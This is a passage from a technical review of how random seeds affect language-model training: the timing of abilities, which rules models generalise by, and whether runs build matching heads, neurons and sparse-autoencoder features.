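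Other work explains why such learning is abrupt. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* also traces the end of a plateau to the learning of the attention pattern. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model that must find one relevant token among many. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token contributes little and the model learns slowly how to use it. As it learns to use the token, attending to it reduces the loss more, and more attention speeds up the learning. In the paper's small transformers, doubling the length of the context lengthened the plateau by about 74%, and doubling the number of times the relevant token appeared shortened it by about 43%. The formulas behind these figures predict a typical wait and include no randomness. The actual wait can vary a lot. In an artificial task from *Marginals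 Before Conditionals* (2026), the wait averaged 10,867 steps across three seeds of one recipe, with a standard deviation of 3,349.

### Starting weights or data order?

The PolyPythias seeds change both the initialization and the batch composition. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between Pythia runs to initialization, but their evidence doesn't separate the two. A run might learn to repeat strings early because of its starting weights, or because it happened to receive many repetitive documents at the right time. Zhao and colleagues also varied initialization and batch composition together in their artificial tasks, though they attribute the results only to the seed.

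The 160-million-weight PolyPythias runs with separate seeds are a weaker test of this question than they seem. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the three runs labeled as having new starting weights don't really have them. Their saved weights differ from the original model's at step 0 but match them exactly at step 1, so something evidently reset them. Training only shrinks the weights for vocabulary entries that never occur in the text, so the direction of those weights provides a further check. At the end of training, it was still almost exactly the same as at step 1.

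The three runs are therefore slightly disturbed repeats of the original, with the same starting weights and the same data order. The disturbance probably came from the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, which seems to have kept a trace of its first calculation on the discarded weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found slightly more variation from data order than from initialization, but its initialization runs all began from the same weights, which undermines the comparison. The nine runs in *Copying Before Suppression* include these three, so its evidence for a dip in every run is less varied than it seemed.

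The three runs that changed only the data order have the same starting weights as the original, so repeating the onset tests on them would show whether data order alone can make the onsets differ between runs. Tang and colleagues also retrained models with new starting weights and the original data order. Testing those would show whether starting weights alone can do the same.

Their own study found another ability that appears at different times in different models. They fine-tuned a copy of a model to favor an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy on those sequences. The second copy often came to favor the same animal, although the sequences contained no mention of it. They repeated this at 15 checkpoints of the 160-million-weight models. The effect was weak at first and then rose sharply, at a different point and by a different amount in each model.

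The training setup mattered here too. A model retrained with the original starting weights, data order and software version developed much like the original. One trained with a newer version of the software improved much less. Tang and colleagues later noticed that the newer version lowers the learning rate more slowly, which may explain the difference.

### Stable averages and chance onsets

These results seem to contradict van der Wal and colleagues, who examined the same Pythia checkpoints, concluded that training is largely stable across seeds, and suggested that core abilities emerge at a consistent stage regardless of model size or seed. Both studies can be right about most of this because they measure different things.

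A benchmark averages over many questions. Suppose each question's onset falls at random anywhere between steps 1,000 and 21,000. The standard deviation of the onset between runs is then about 5,800 steps for one question and about 580 steps for the average of 100 independent questions. The checkpoints that van der Wal and colleagues tested were too far apart to show a difference that small.

If all 100 questions depended on the same head, the average would vary by 5,800 steps too, and some runs would lag behind on the whole benchmark. Apart from the two failed runs, the benchmark curves show no sign of delays that large. So most of the chance variation probably affects particular skills or kinds of prompt, and delays to something that everything else depends on are probably rare.

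The moderate agreement between PolyPythias runs on individual answers fits this picture. In the GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues, the step at which a token is learned has a correlation of 0.84 between runs. If that step has a part common to all runs and a part specific to each, roughly 16% of the variance comes from chance and the rest from differences between tokens.

The choice of tests also hides some failures. Van der Wal and colleagues used benchmarks that were either too hard for every model or within reach of all of them, so none could reveal an ability that only some runs have. Such abilities are most likely to be found near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn, which is where Baherwani and colleagues found their failed runs.

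Induction heads fit both accounts. Within a training recipe, they form at about the same time across seeds, and the simple task of completing "atten" with "tion", which depends on them, appears early even in small Pythia models. Continuing a longer string or identifying who receives the gift requires more heads with the right attention patterns, and runs diverge on these tasks. Larger and smaller models first improve in accuracy at the same time, but they do not gain these later abilities at the same time.

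Among the 410-million-weight runs, a run with a poor average benchmark score could still copy better than runs with normal scores. All ten solved the repetition prompt, including the two that collapsed on the benchmarks. Seed 4, by far the worst on the benchmarks, also solved every prompt in the larger copying set, while seeds 2 and 8, whose benchmark scores were normal, did not.

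## Why do models with equal test scores follow different rules on new data?

Models with equal test scores can follow different rules on new data because several rules often fit the training data equally well. These rules give the same answers on ordinary test questions and differ only on an out-of-distribution test, where the inputs differ systematically from the training data. The rule a run learns depends partly on chance, though the data and the architecture strongly affect the odds.

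### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

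On unseen MNLI pairs, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

A model can do well on MNLI with the shortcut of answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The HANS test includes pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On such swaps of subject and object, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0%, which means answering "implies" every time, to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, because the only possible answers on HANS are "implies" and "doesn't imply".

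The table shows the results on the five types of HANS pair that use this shortcut as a trap.

| First sentence contains | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a subject, a verb and an object, which the second sentence swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
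| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb ("was stopped by the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Even the best runs did only modestly better than guessing, so no run learned the correct rule. The runs differ in how heavily they rely on the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so the differences among them don't measure the effect of the pretraining seed. They suspected that repeating the pretraining too would make the models vary more.

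### When the data fit more than one rule

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give this problem a name. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. Write R(f) for the average loss of a model f on such data. If two rules f and g agree on nearly every training input, then

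R(f) ≈ R(g)

Training lowers the loss R, which is almost the same for the rules f and g, so it barely favors one over the other. Which rule a model learns depends on the seed and on which rule is easier to reach with the given architecture and update method.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the training data reward the wrong rule. In some photographs of skin lesions, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. A model that uses the ink gets a lower loss, so every run should learn to use it, whatever the seed. Repeated runs can therefore help diagnose a failure. If all runs fail in the same way, the cause probably lies in the recipe, and if only some fail, the recipe is probably underspecified.

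HANS seems to contain both kinds of failure. Accuracy on subject-object swaps depended heavily on the fine-tuning seed, whereas all 100 models failed on passives. But the 100 models share one pretraining run, so the failure on passives could be specific to that run.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to separate the effects of the two stages. Accuracy on unseen MNLI pairs stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Scores varied much more on most of the harder tests, which included HANS and MNLI pairs with spelling mistakes, and both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds affected them. The rank correlation between a model's MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would be almost no help in finding one that does well on HANS.

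The paper reports an F statistic for each test, which compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation among fine-tunings of the same run. With 20 fine-tunings per run, it gives an estimate of how much of the variance comes from pretraining:

share from pretraining ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

For HANS, F is 4.95 and the share is about 16%. For MNLI pairs with spelling mistakes, F is 25.11 and the share is about 55%. Five pretraining runs give only rough estimates, but the pretraining seed clearly matters more on some tests than on others.

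The 278 models of Yang and Park were just as hard to tell apart with ordinary tests. Their accuracy on the mixed city groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, but the models that failed on mixed groups did as well as those that succeeded on familiar kinds of city pairs, where the median accuracy was 0.89.

Yang and Park also paired the starting weights from each of ten pretraining runs with the data order from each. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. So there seem to be no lucky initializations that a developer could save and reuse, because a good result comes from a particular combination of starting weights and data order.

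### Blending the weights of two models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether models that follow different rules also lie in different regions of the space of possible weights. They took the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues and blended them in pairs:

blended weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from model B to model A. At several points on the line, they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. The barrier between A and B is the largest amount by which the blend's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

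barrier = max over α of [L(blend) − α L(A) − (1 − α) L(B)]

If A and B both have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.4. If all the blends have about the same loss as A and B, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the largest barrier on any part of the line between them. This gave two clusters, although the grouping used no HANS results:

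| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 88 | 12 |
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of that HANS accuracy | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

The models in the smaller cluster behave as if word order didn't matter. The larger cluster is sensitive to sentence structure, but it tends to treat a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Neither cluster follows the correct rule, and the smaller one does better on sentences of this second kind.

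The two strategies don't fit the data quite equally well, since the larger cluster scores half a point higher on MNLI. That gap would be hard to notice in a single model.

More training might not move a run to the other cluster. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 models to recognize when two Quora questions mean the same thing, and tracked them during training. Models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted to the better one, but models near the center of either cluster settled more firmly there. The clusters on this task differed little, averaging 0.436 and 0.424 on a test of reordered sentences. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models was separate from the rest, and it did better on unfamiliar material.

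The two MNLI clusters are separate in the sense that the loss rises along a straight line between a model in one and a model in the other. But Juneja and colleagues could also connect models from the two clusters by a curved path on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant.

The models that do well on the word-overlap pairs differ from those that do badly mainly in their last layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 models on these pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining two models early in the network barely reduced MNLI accuracy. When more than about 75% of the layers came from the first model, joining a good model to a bad one clearly reduced accuracy, while joining two from the same group still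 had almost no effect. This is partly to be expected, because all 100 models were fine-tuned from identical BERT weights. Models from separate pretraining runs might well differ earlier in the network.

### Two rules for making a question

The BERT experiments started from a pretrained model and used tests in which the competing shortcuts overlap. Later work mostly trains small models from scratch on artificial English, where the experimenter knows exactly which rules fit the data.

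The usual task is to turn a statement into a question. The statement "My cat does chase the birds that do sing" becomes "Does my cat chase the birds that do sing?" Two rules give this answer:

- The **linear rule** moves the first auxiliary verb to the front.
- The **hierarchical rule**, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause.

Every question in the training data fits both rules. The out-of-distribution test uses statements such as "My cat that doesn't purr does sleep". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my cat that doesn't purr sleep?" and the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my cat that purr does sleep?" A model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule.

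The training data also include statements that the model only has to copy. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed that these statements largely determine which rule the model learns, even though copying doesn't require moving verbs. Their effect depends on whether they contain center-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause. In "The cat that chased the birds does sleep", the noun nearest to "does" is "birds", but the subject is "cat", so a model has to track the sentence's structure to predict the verb well. In "The cat does chase the birds that do sing", the second clause comes at the end, and nearby words are enough to predict the verbs.

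Qin and colleagues trained models of about 19 million weights, using 50 seeds for each data set. Without center-embedded statements in the training data, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the runs strongly favored that rule. In both cases, every run answered ordinary test questions perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues varied the mix in more detail, with 80 seeds per setting and training runs twice as long. When 10% of the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule, average accuracy on the out-of-distribution test jumped from near 0% to about 80%. As with the abilities in the previous section, individual runs were split, with some at 0% and the others between 80% and 100%. Some runs still followed the linear rule when 90% or even 100% of the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule.

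Depth also changed the pattern. With the mix at 90%, the three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models reached 100%, but some were at 0%. The deeper models applied a single rule more consistently, so two runs of the same recipe could give opposite answers to every question.

### Runs that never settle

Some runs don't settle on a rule at all. Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and measured how much its out-of-distribution accuracy moved:

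instability = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

In the question task, all the stable runs ended at 100% or 0%. The unstable runs fluctuated and could finish anywhere in between, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect throughout. The two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. The rule an unstable run seems to follow depends on when training stops.

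Mixed data made instability more common. So did a moderate variety of sentence structures, as Qin and colleagues found by changing the number of distinct structures among the center-embedded statements:

| Distinct structures | What happened across 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Runs were stable, but they applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen in training |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swung during training, and seeds disagreed |
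| 50 or more | Runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule |

Qin and colleagues suggest that competition between the two rules also explains a known delay in this task, where a model follows the linear rule for a long time before switching to the hierarchical one. When the data strongly favored one rule, the models learned it directly.

### Can researchers see the rule from inside?

A model's internal parts might reveal which rule it follows when ordinary questions can't. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tested this on 79 question-forming models that differed essentially only in their seeds, looking for attention heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the model writes the question. The search used only ordinary questions, on which all 79 models scored perfectly.

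They found such a head in 59 of the models. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that about 45 of those 59 models (76%) followed the hierarchical rule more often than not, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without the head (40%). The head is a useful sign of which rule a model follows, but it is far from a reliable test of a single model.

The sign was stronger in a second task, in which 270 tiny transformers were trained to recognize properly nested strings of parentheses. In the training data, correct strings such as (()) have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and are properly nested, while incorrect strings fail both tests. A model can therefore classify them by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers for )(, which has equal numbers but isn't nested. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with an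 attention head that tracked the nesting followed the nesting rule on most test strings. However, looking for such a head missed about a third of the models that followed the nesting rule.

Predicting an unseen model's rule from its depth, width and other settings worked even better, as long as the researchers had already seen other runs with those settings. For new settings, these predictions were about as good as chance. They ranked a nesting model above another model with a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the heads.

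A head whose presence predicts which rule a model follows doesn't necessarily carry out that rule. When the researchers forced all attention to be uniform, models with one type of nesting head got worse at the nesting rule, but models with another type got better. In the question task, disabling the heads that predicted the rule had almost no effect. A head can therefore be a by-product of learning a rule, or can even interfere with it. This limits what one can conclude from finding the same head in two runs.

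### What narrows the spread?

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues proposed training on more kinds of sentences and using models with stronger built-in preferences. Researchers have since tested both remedies and also looked at model size.

**More varied data** is the best-supported way to get runs to follow the correct rule. In the question task, nearly all of Qin and colleagues' runs learned the correct rule when the training data had enough center-embedded statements with enough different structures. When the data had no center-embedded statements, the runs agreed on the wrong rule. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that the data clearly favor one rule, which may not be the intended one. Adding a little data that supports the correct rule can at first make the runs differ more, because the rules then compete.

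Zhao and colleagues still found failures when all the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule, and they suspect that these statements weren't varied enough. Repeating such experiments with natural text would help, and *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) shows how to build the data. It uses Wikipedia in English, German, Russian and Japanese to make pairs of training sets with the same number of tokens, where one set in each pair lacks the sentences that support the hierarchical rule. Such a comparison needs several seeds for each set.

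**Built-in preferences** can have a large effect on which rule a model learns. The parentheses experiment also included LSTMs, older networks that read one token at a time and update a running memory. None of them learned to count, and all scored above 60% on the nesting test, whereas about a quarter of the transformers followed the counting rule perfectly. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, reduced the variation between models but didn't consistently favor one rule. All the one-layer transformers trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, while 18 of the 30 trained without it judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. In two-layer models, weight decay favored nesting.

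Larger models don't always agree more across seeds. In the parentheses task, one-layer transformers never learned the nesting rule, two-layer models leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied most. Of 90 three-layer runs, 13 scored at least 90% and 20 scored below 10%. In the question task, the scores formed one middling cluster with three layers and two extreme clusters with six. These results are compatible with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models' predictions become more alike late in training, because their measurements used ordinary text, on which the competing rules mostly agree. The models in the question and parentheses experiments are all tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the split persists in models with billions of weights.

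Changes to pretraining and fine-tuning may also help. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. It did better on the word-overlap pairs, and its fine-tuned copies formed no clear clusters. But the team compared only one pretrained BERT with one pretrained RoBERTa, so the pretraining seed could explain some of the difference. The clusters also largely disappeared when they trained BERT's new classifier alone before training the whole model. This made the runs more alike, but their accuracy on the word-overlap pairs changed only slightly.

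## Do different runs build the same internal parts?

Training runs that differ only in random seed mostly develop the same kinds of internal parts at about the same time, but the location of these parts and the way functions are divided among them vary. Individual neurons rarely have a close counterpart in another run, though broader structure matches much better. Some of the apparent differences come from the tools researchers use to look for that structure.

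### Heads that attend to the previous token

Previous-token heads, which the induction mechanism needs, are a good first test because they are simple and useful to any language model. Trott looked for them in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), running each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. Trott scored each head by the average share of its attention that went from each token to the one before it, and recorded the highest score of any head at each checkpoint.

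At every model size, the highest score stays low until about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and then climbs. The curves have an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

As with the probe scores, these high correlations are weak evidence that the timing matches closely, because Trott used 16 checkpoints, only three or four of them after step 1,000.

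Larger models showed an earlier onset, a steeper climb and a higher peak. Part of this may come from the measure, since the highest score among the 410-million-weight model's 384 heads will tend to be higher than the highest among the smallest model's 24. Trott also dates the onset by when the climb exceeds certain thresholds, which a steeper curve reaches sooner. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Aoyama and colleagues, who found that model size made no significant difference to when induction heads form.

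The heads' locations were much less regular. Apart from the split between layers 3 and 4 in the smallest model, the model sizes had little in common except a loose peak in the middle layers.

Trott borrowed the five kinds of sameness from neuroscientists' ways of classifying cells, and calls them "axes of correspondence". The previous-token heads do well on one axis and poorly on another:

| Axis | Two parts correspond if they | Previous-token heads across seeds |
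|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | The attention pattern matches, but Trott did not test the heads' effect on predictions |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training | Yes, near step 1,000 |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Only loosely |
| Relational | work with the same other parts | Trott did not test this |
| Configurational | occupy the same region among the possible weights | Trott did not test this |

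Trott regards only the functional axis as strictly necessary. Agreement on the others adds confidence that two parts really are the same.

### Heads that help tell word senses apart

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines when the same nine small Pythia models learn that "lamb" means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for the word in two sentences, then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for the 14-million-weight model and 52% for the 410-million-weight model.

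They then searched for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that determines its meaning. In the original 14-million-weight run, they found two such heads in layer 3. Disabling them lowered the model's score by about 21 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer.

Rivière and Trott repeated the search on the nine other seeds of that model, using all 154 checkpoints. The score jumped at similar steps in every seed, and the strongest head's attention changed most between the neighboring checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. That head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

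It is unclear whether these heads differ from previous-token heads. In the test sentences, the helpful word always comes directly before the noun, so a previous-token head would score just as well. Rivière and Trott checked this in the original run by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". They did not repeat this check on the other seeds, so the split between layers 3 and 4 may be the same one Trott found among previous-token heads.

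### Four runs with one overall layout

*Embryology of a Language Model* compares all the attention heads of a model at once. It uses the four two-layer models of Wang and colleagues, which have 3 million weights and 16 heads each. For each head and each token of text, the researchers make many small random changes to the weights and calculate a number called the susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss from changing this head, loss on this token − overall loss)

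Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head. If a number is negative, changes to the head that hurt the model in general also make the token harder to predict, so the head helps to predict the token. If it is positive, the head makes the token harder to predict. A program then places 260,000 tokens on a map, putting tokens with similar numbers close together.

The maps look alike in all four runs. They are long and thin, and the same kinds of token, such as word beginnings, word endings and tokens that continue a repeated pattern, occupy the same regions. As with the induction heads, the slots of the first-layer heads differ from run to run:

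| Run | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Head that attends to the current token (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd and 5th | 6th | 7th and 8th |
| 2 | 2nd | 7th | 1st |
| 3 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |
| 4 | 1st and 4th | 7th | 2nd and 4th |

In each run, the number of previous-token heads equals the number of induction heads. Runs that split one of these jobs between two heads may tend to split the other too. But with two runs that split each job and two that don't, the numbers would match by chance one time in six.

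The runs differ most clearly in the "spacing fin", the paper's name for a cluster of blank-space tokens that follow many other blanks, as in indented code. In the first two runs, a group of these tokens broke away from the rest of the map during training. In the first run, which the researchers studied most closely, the group later rejoined the map. No group broke away in the other two runs, but all four runs had a fin by the end.

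The paper shows only four checkpoints per run, chosen to fit the stages of the first run, so a short-lived separation in another run could fall between them. The researchers compared the maps by eye and did not measure how similar they are. A single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in the first run's susceptibilities, so the long, thin shape mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole help or hinder each token. That may depend more on the text than on how a run arranged its heads.

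### Matching individual neurons

The heads in these small models are few enough to check one by one, but a model also contains many thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's internal vector and turns it into a single output, its activation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the neurons of Stanford's five runs of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They recorded the activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one run, looked for the neuron in each other run whose activations correlated with it best. They then calculated

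excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of a layer's neurons

and averaged this over the four other runs. The subtraction matters because two layers that carry the same information will produce some high correlations even if no individual neurons match. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

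In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test for matching across runs. The share was about the same in the 160-million-weight Pythia model and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%. A neuron with a close match in one other run usually had one in all the others, and matching neurons tended to be at similar depths in the network.

The universal neurons are mostly inactive but respond strongly to specific inputs. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, another is active in medical texts, and 18 letters of the alphabet each have at least one neuron that responds to them.

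The same kinds of neurons recur across runs more consistently than individual neurons do. In all five GPT-2 Medium runs, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens, such as years, become more common from about the middle of the network. Near the end of the network, neurons that lower the probability of such groups become far more numerous.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 Small runs through training, using 5 million tokens and checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through:

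| Excess correlation above | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers, over 90% were. The share of neurons that were universal at step 100,000 was already about four fifths of the share at step 300,000, at every threshold used. Most universal neurons therefore seem to form before the first checkpoint in the study. Exactly when they form is unknown, but Stanford's runs have hundreds of earlier checkpoints that could be used to find out.

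Nandan and colleagues also set groups of neurons to zero, and found that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing a comparison group. They describe that group as all the non-universal neurons, which would mean about 95% of the neurons barely matter. This is hard to believe, and the experiment needs repeating with groups of equal size.

### A tool that disagrees with itself

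If few neurons match, two runs might still share patterns that are spread over many neurons. The usual tool for finding such patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that a researcher trains on the internal vectors of a finished model. It rebuilds each vector h from a few entries in a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present. The function σ sets most of the strengths in z to zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the directions of the remaining entries to give ĥ, which should be close to h. The entries are called features, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency.

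The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its seed can change the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

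Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so an interpretable feature isn't necessarily reproducible. Autoencoders agreed less when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained longer. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features for each vector.

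Autoencoders trained on the same run can learn different features, which makes it hard to compare two runs. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each run and finds that 40% of the features match. In Pythia-160M, two autoencoders trained on the same run agree about that well, so the mismatch would not be evidence that the runs differ. For a fair comparison, the researcher needs at least two autoencoders per run to compare the agreement between runs with the agreement within each.

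Part of the instability comes from stopping too early. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on a small model that does modular addition. After 20 passes through the data, the autoencoders rebuilt the vectors about as well as they ever would, but agreement between seeds kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. A researcher who stops when reconstruction is good will therefore underestimate how much the autoencoders can agree.

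### Unstable features in stable regions

More training doesn't remove the problem completely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of the features still reappeared in almost no other run. Their main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one.

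The unstable features matter less to the model. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, and they mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. A position on a flat map can be given by its distance north and east, or equally well by its distance northeast and northwest. Similarly, if the model's vectors vary within a plane, two autoencoders can learn different axes for it, and then none of their features will match even though both cover the same plane.

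To test whether this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 80 features with independent directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 independent features in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features also described the other autoencoders' unstable features well.

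This is a good but incomplete reply to the stronger reading of Paulo and Belrose, that the features are arbitrary. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Nearly all the stable features disappeared when the autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. So the stable features seem to reflect something the language model learned, which makes them safer to compare between training runs than the other features.

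### Two runs that differ by a rotation

Even if two training runs learned exactly the same features, those features would not transfer directly from one run to the other, because the coordinates of the internal vectors are arbitrary. If every internal vector were rotated in the same way, and the weights that read and write the vectors changed to match, the model would make nearly the same predictions. It still makes sense to compare neurons one by one, because each neuron applies its function separately to its own weighted sum of inputs.

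McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the effect of this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder trained on one seed failed completely on the vectors of another. Its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector every time. McCann then fed the same batch of text to both models and found the rotation R that best lined up their vectors:

R = the rotation that minimizes Σ ‖h_A − R h_B‖²

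After this one rotation, the first seed's autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the second seed's vectors, within 2.5 percentage points of its result on the first seed's vectors. The rotations looked random. A random rotation in d dimensions should differ from no rotation by about √(2d), which is 32 for this model's 512 dimensions, and the measured distances were within 0.1% of that.

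This is strong evidence that the runs arrange much of their information in the same way. But explained variance can depend mostly on a few directions in which the vectors vary a lot, so a good score doesn't guarantee that rare features match.

One of McCann's other results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, 98% of the decoder directions in one seed's autoencoder had a match in another's with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was over 0.9. If the vectors differed by a random rotation, the best match among thousands of directions should be only about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many decoder directions stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting weights inflated the agreement in an earlier study of a different model.

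A rotation also doesn't show that the same components have the same function in each run. McCann trained a two-layer model with about 104,000 weights to track nested brackets, with five seeds that shared their input and output weights. The importance of each component, as predicted from the first run, had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with its measured importance in the others. McCann has not tested the rotation result on models with 10 billion weights or more.

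## How do small random differences lead to different models?

Training amplifies small differences between runs. Changing a single weight at the start can lead to a different solution, so in long runs it matters little whether the first difference came from the starting weights, the data order or the hardware. The data still determine most of what a model learns. Chance matters most when two patterns are about equally easy to learn, or when a skill doesn't lower the loss until the model has learned every part of it.

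### Changing one weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how much a small change to the weights matters at each stage of training:

1. Train a network for t steps, then make two copies of it.
2. Make a small random change to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the hardware set to give exactly repeatable results.
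4. Compare the two finished networks.

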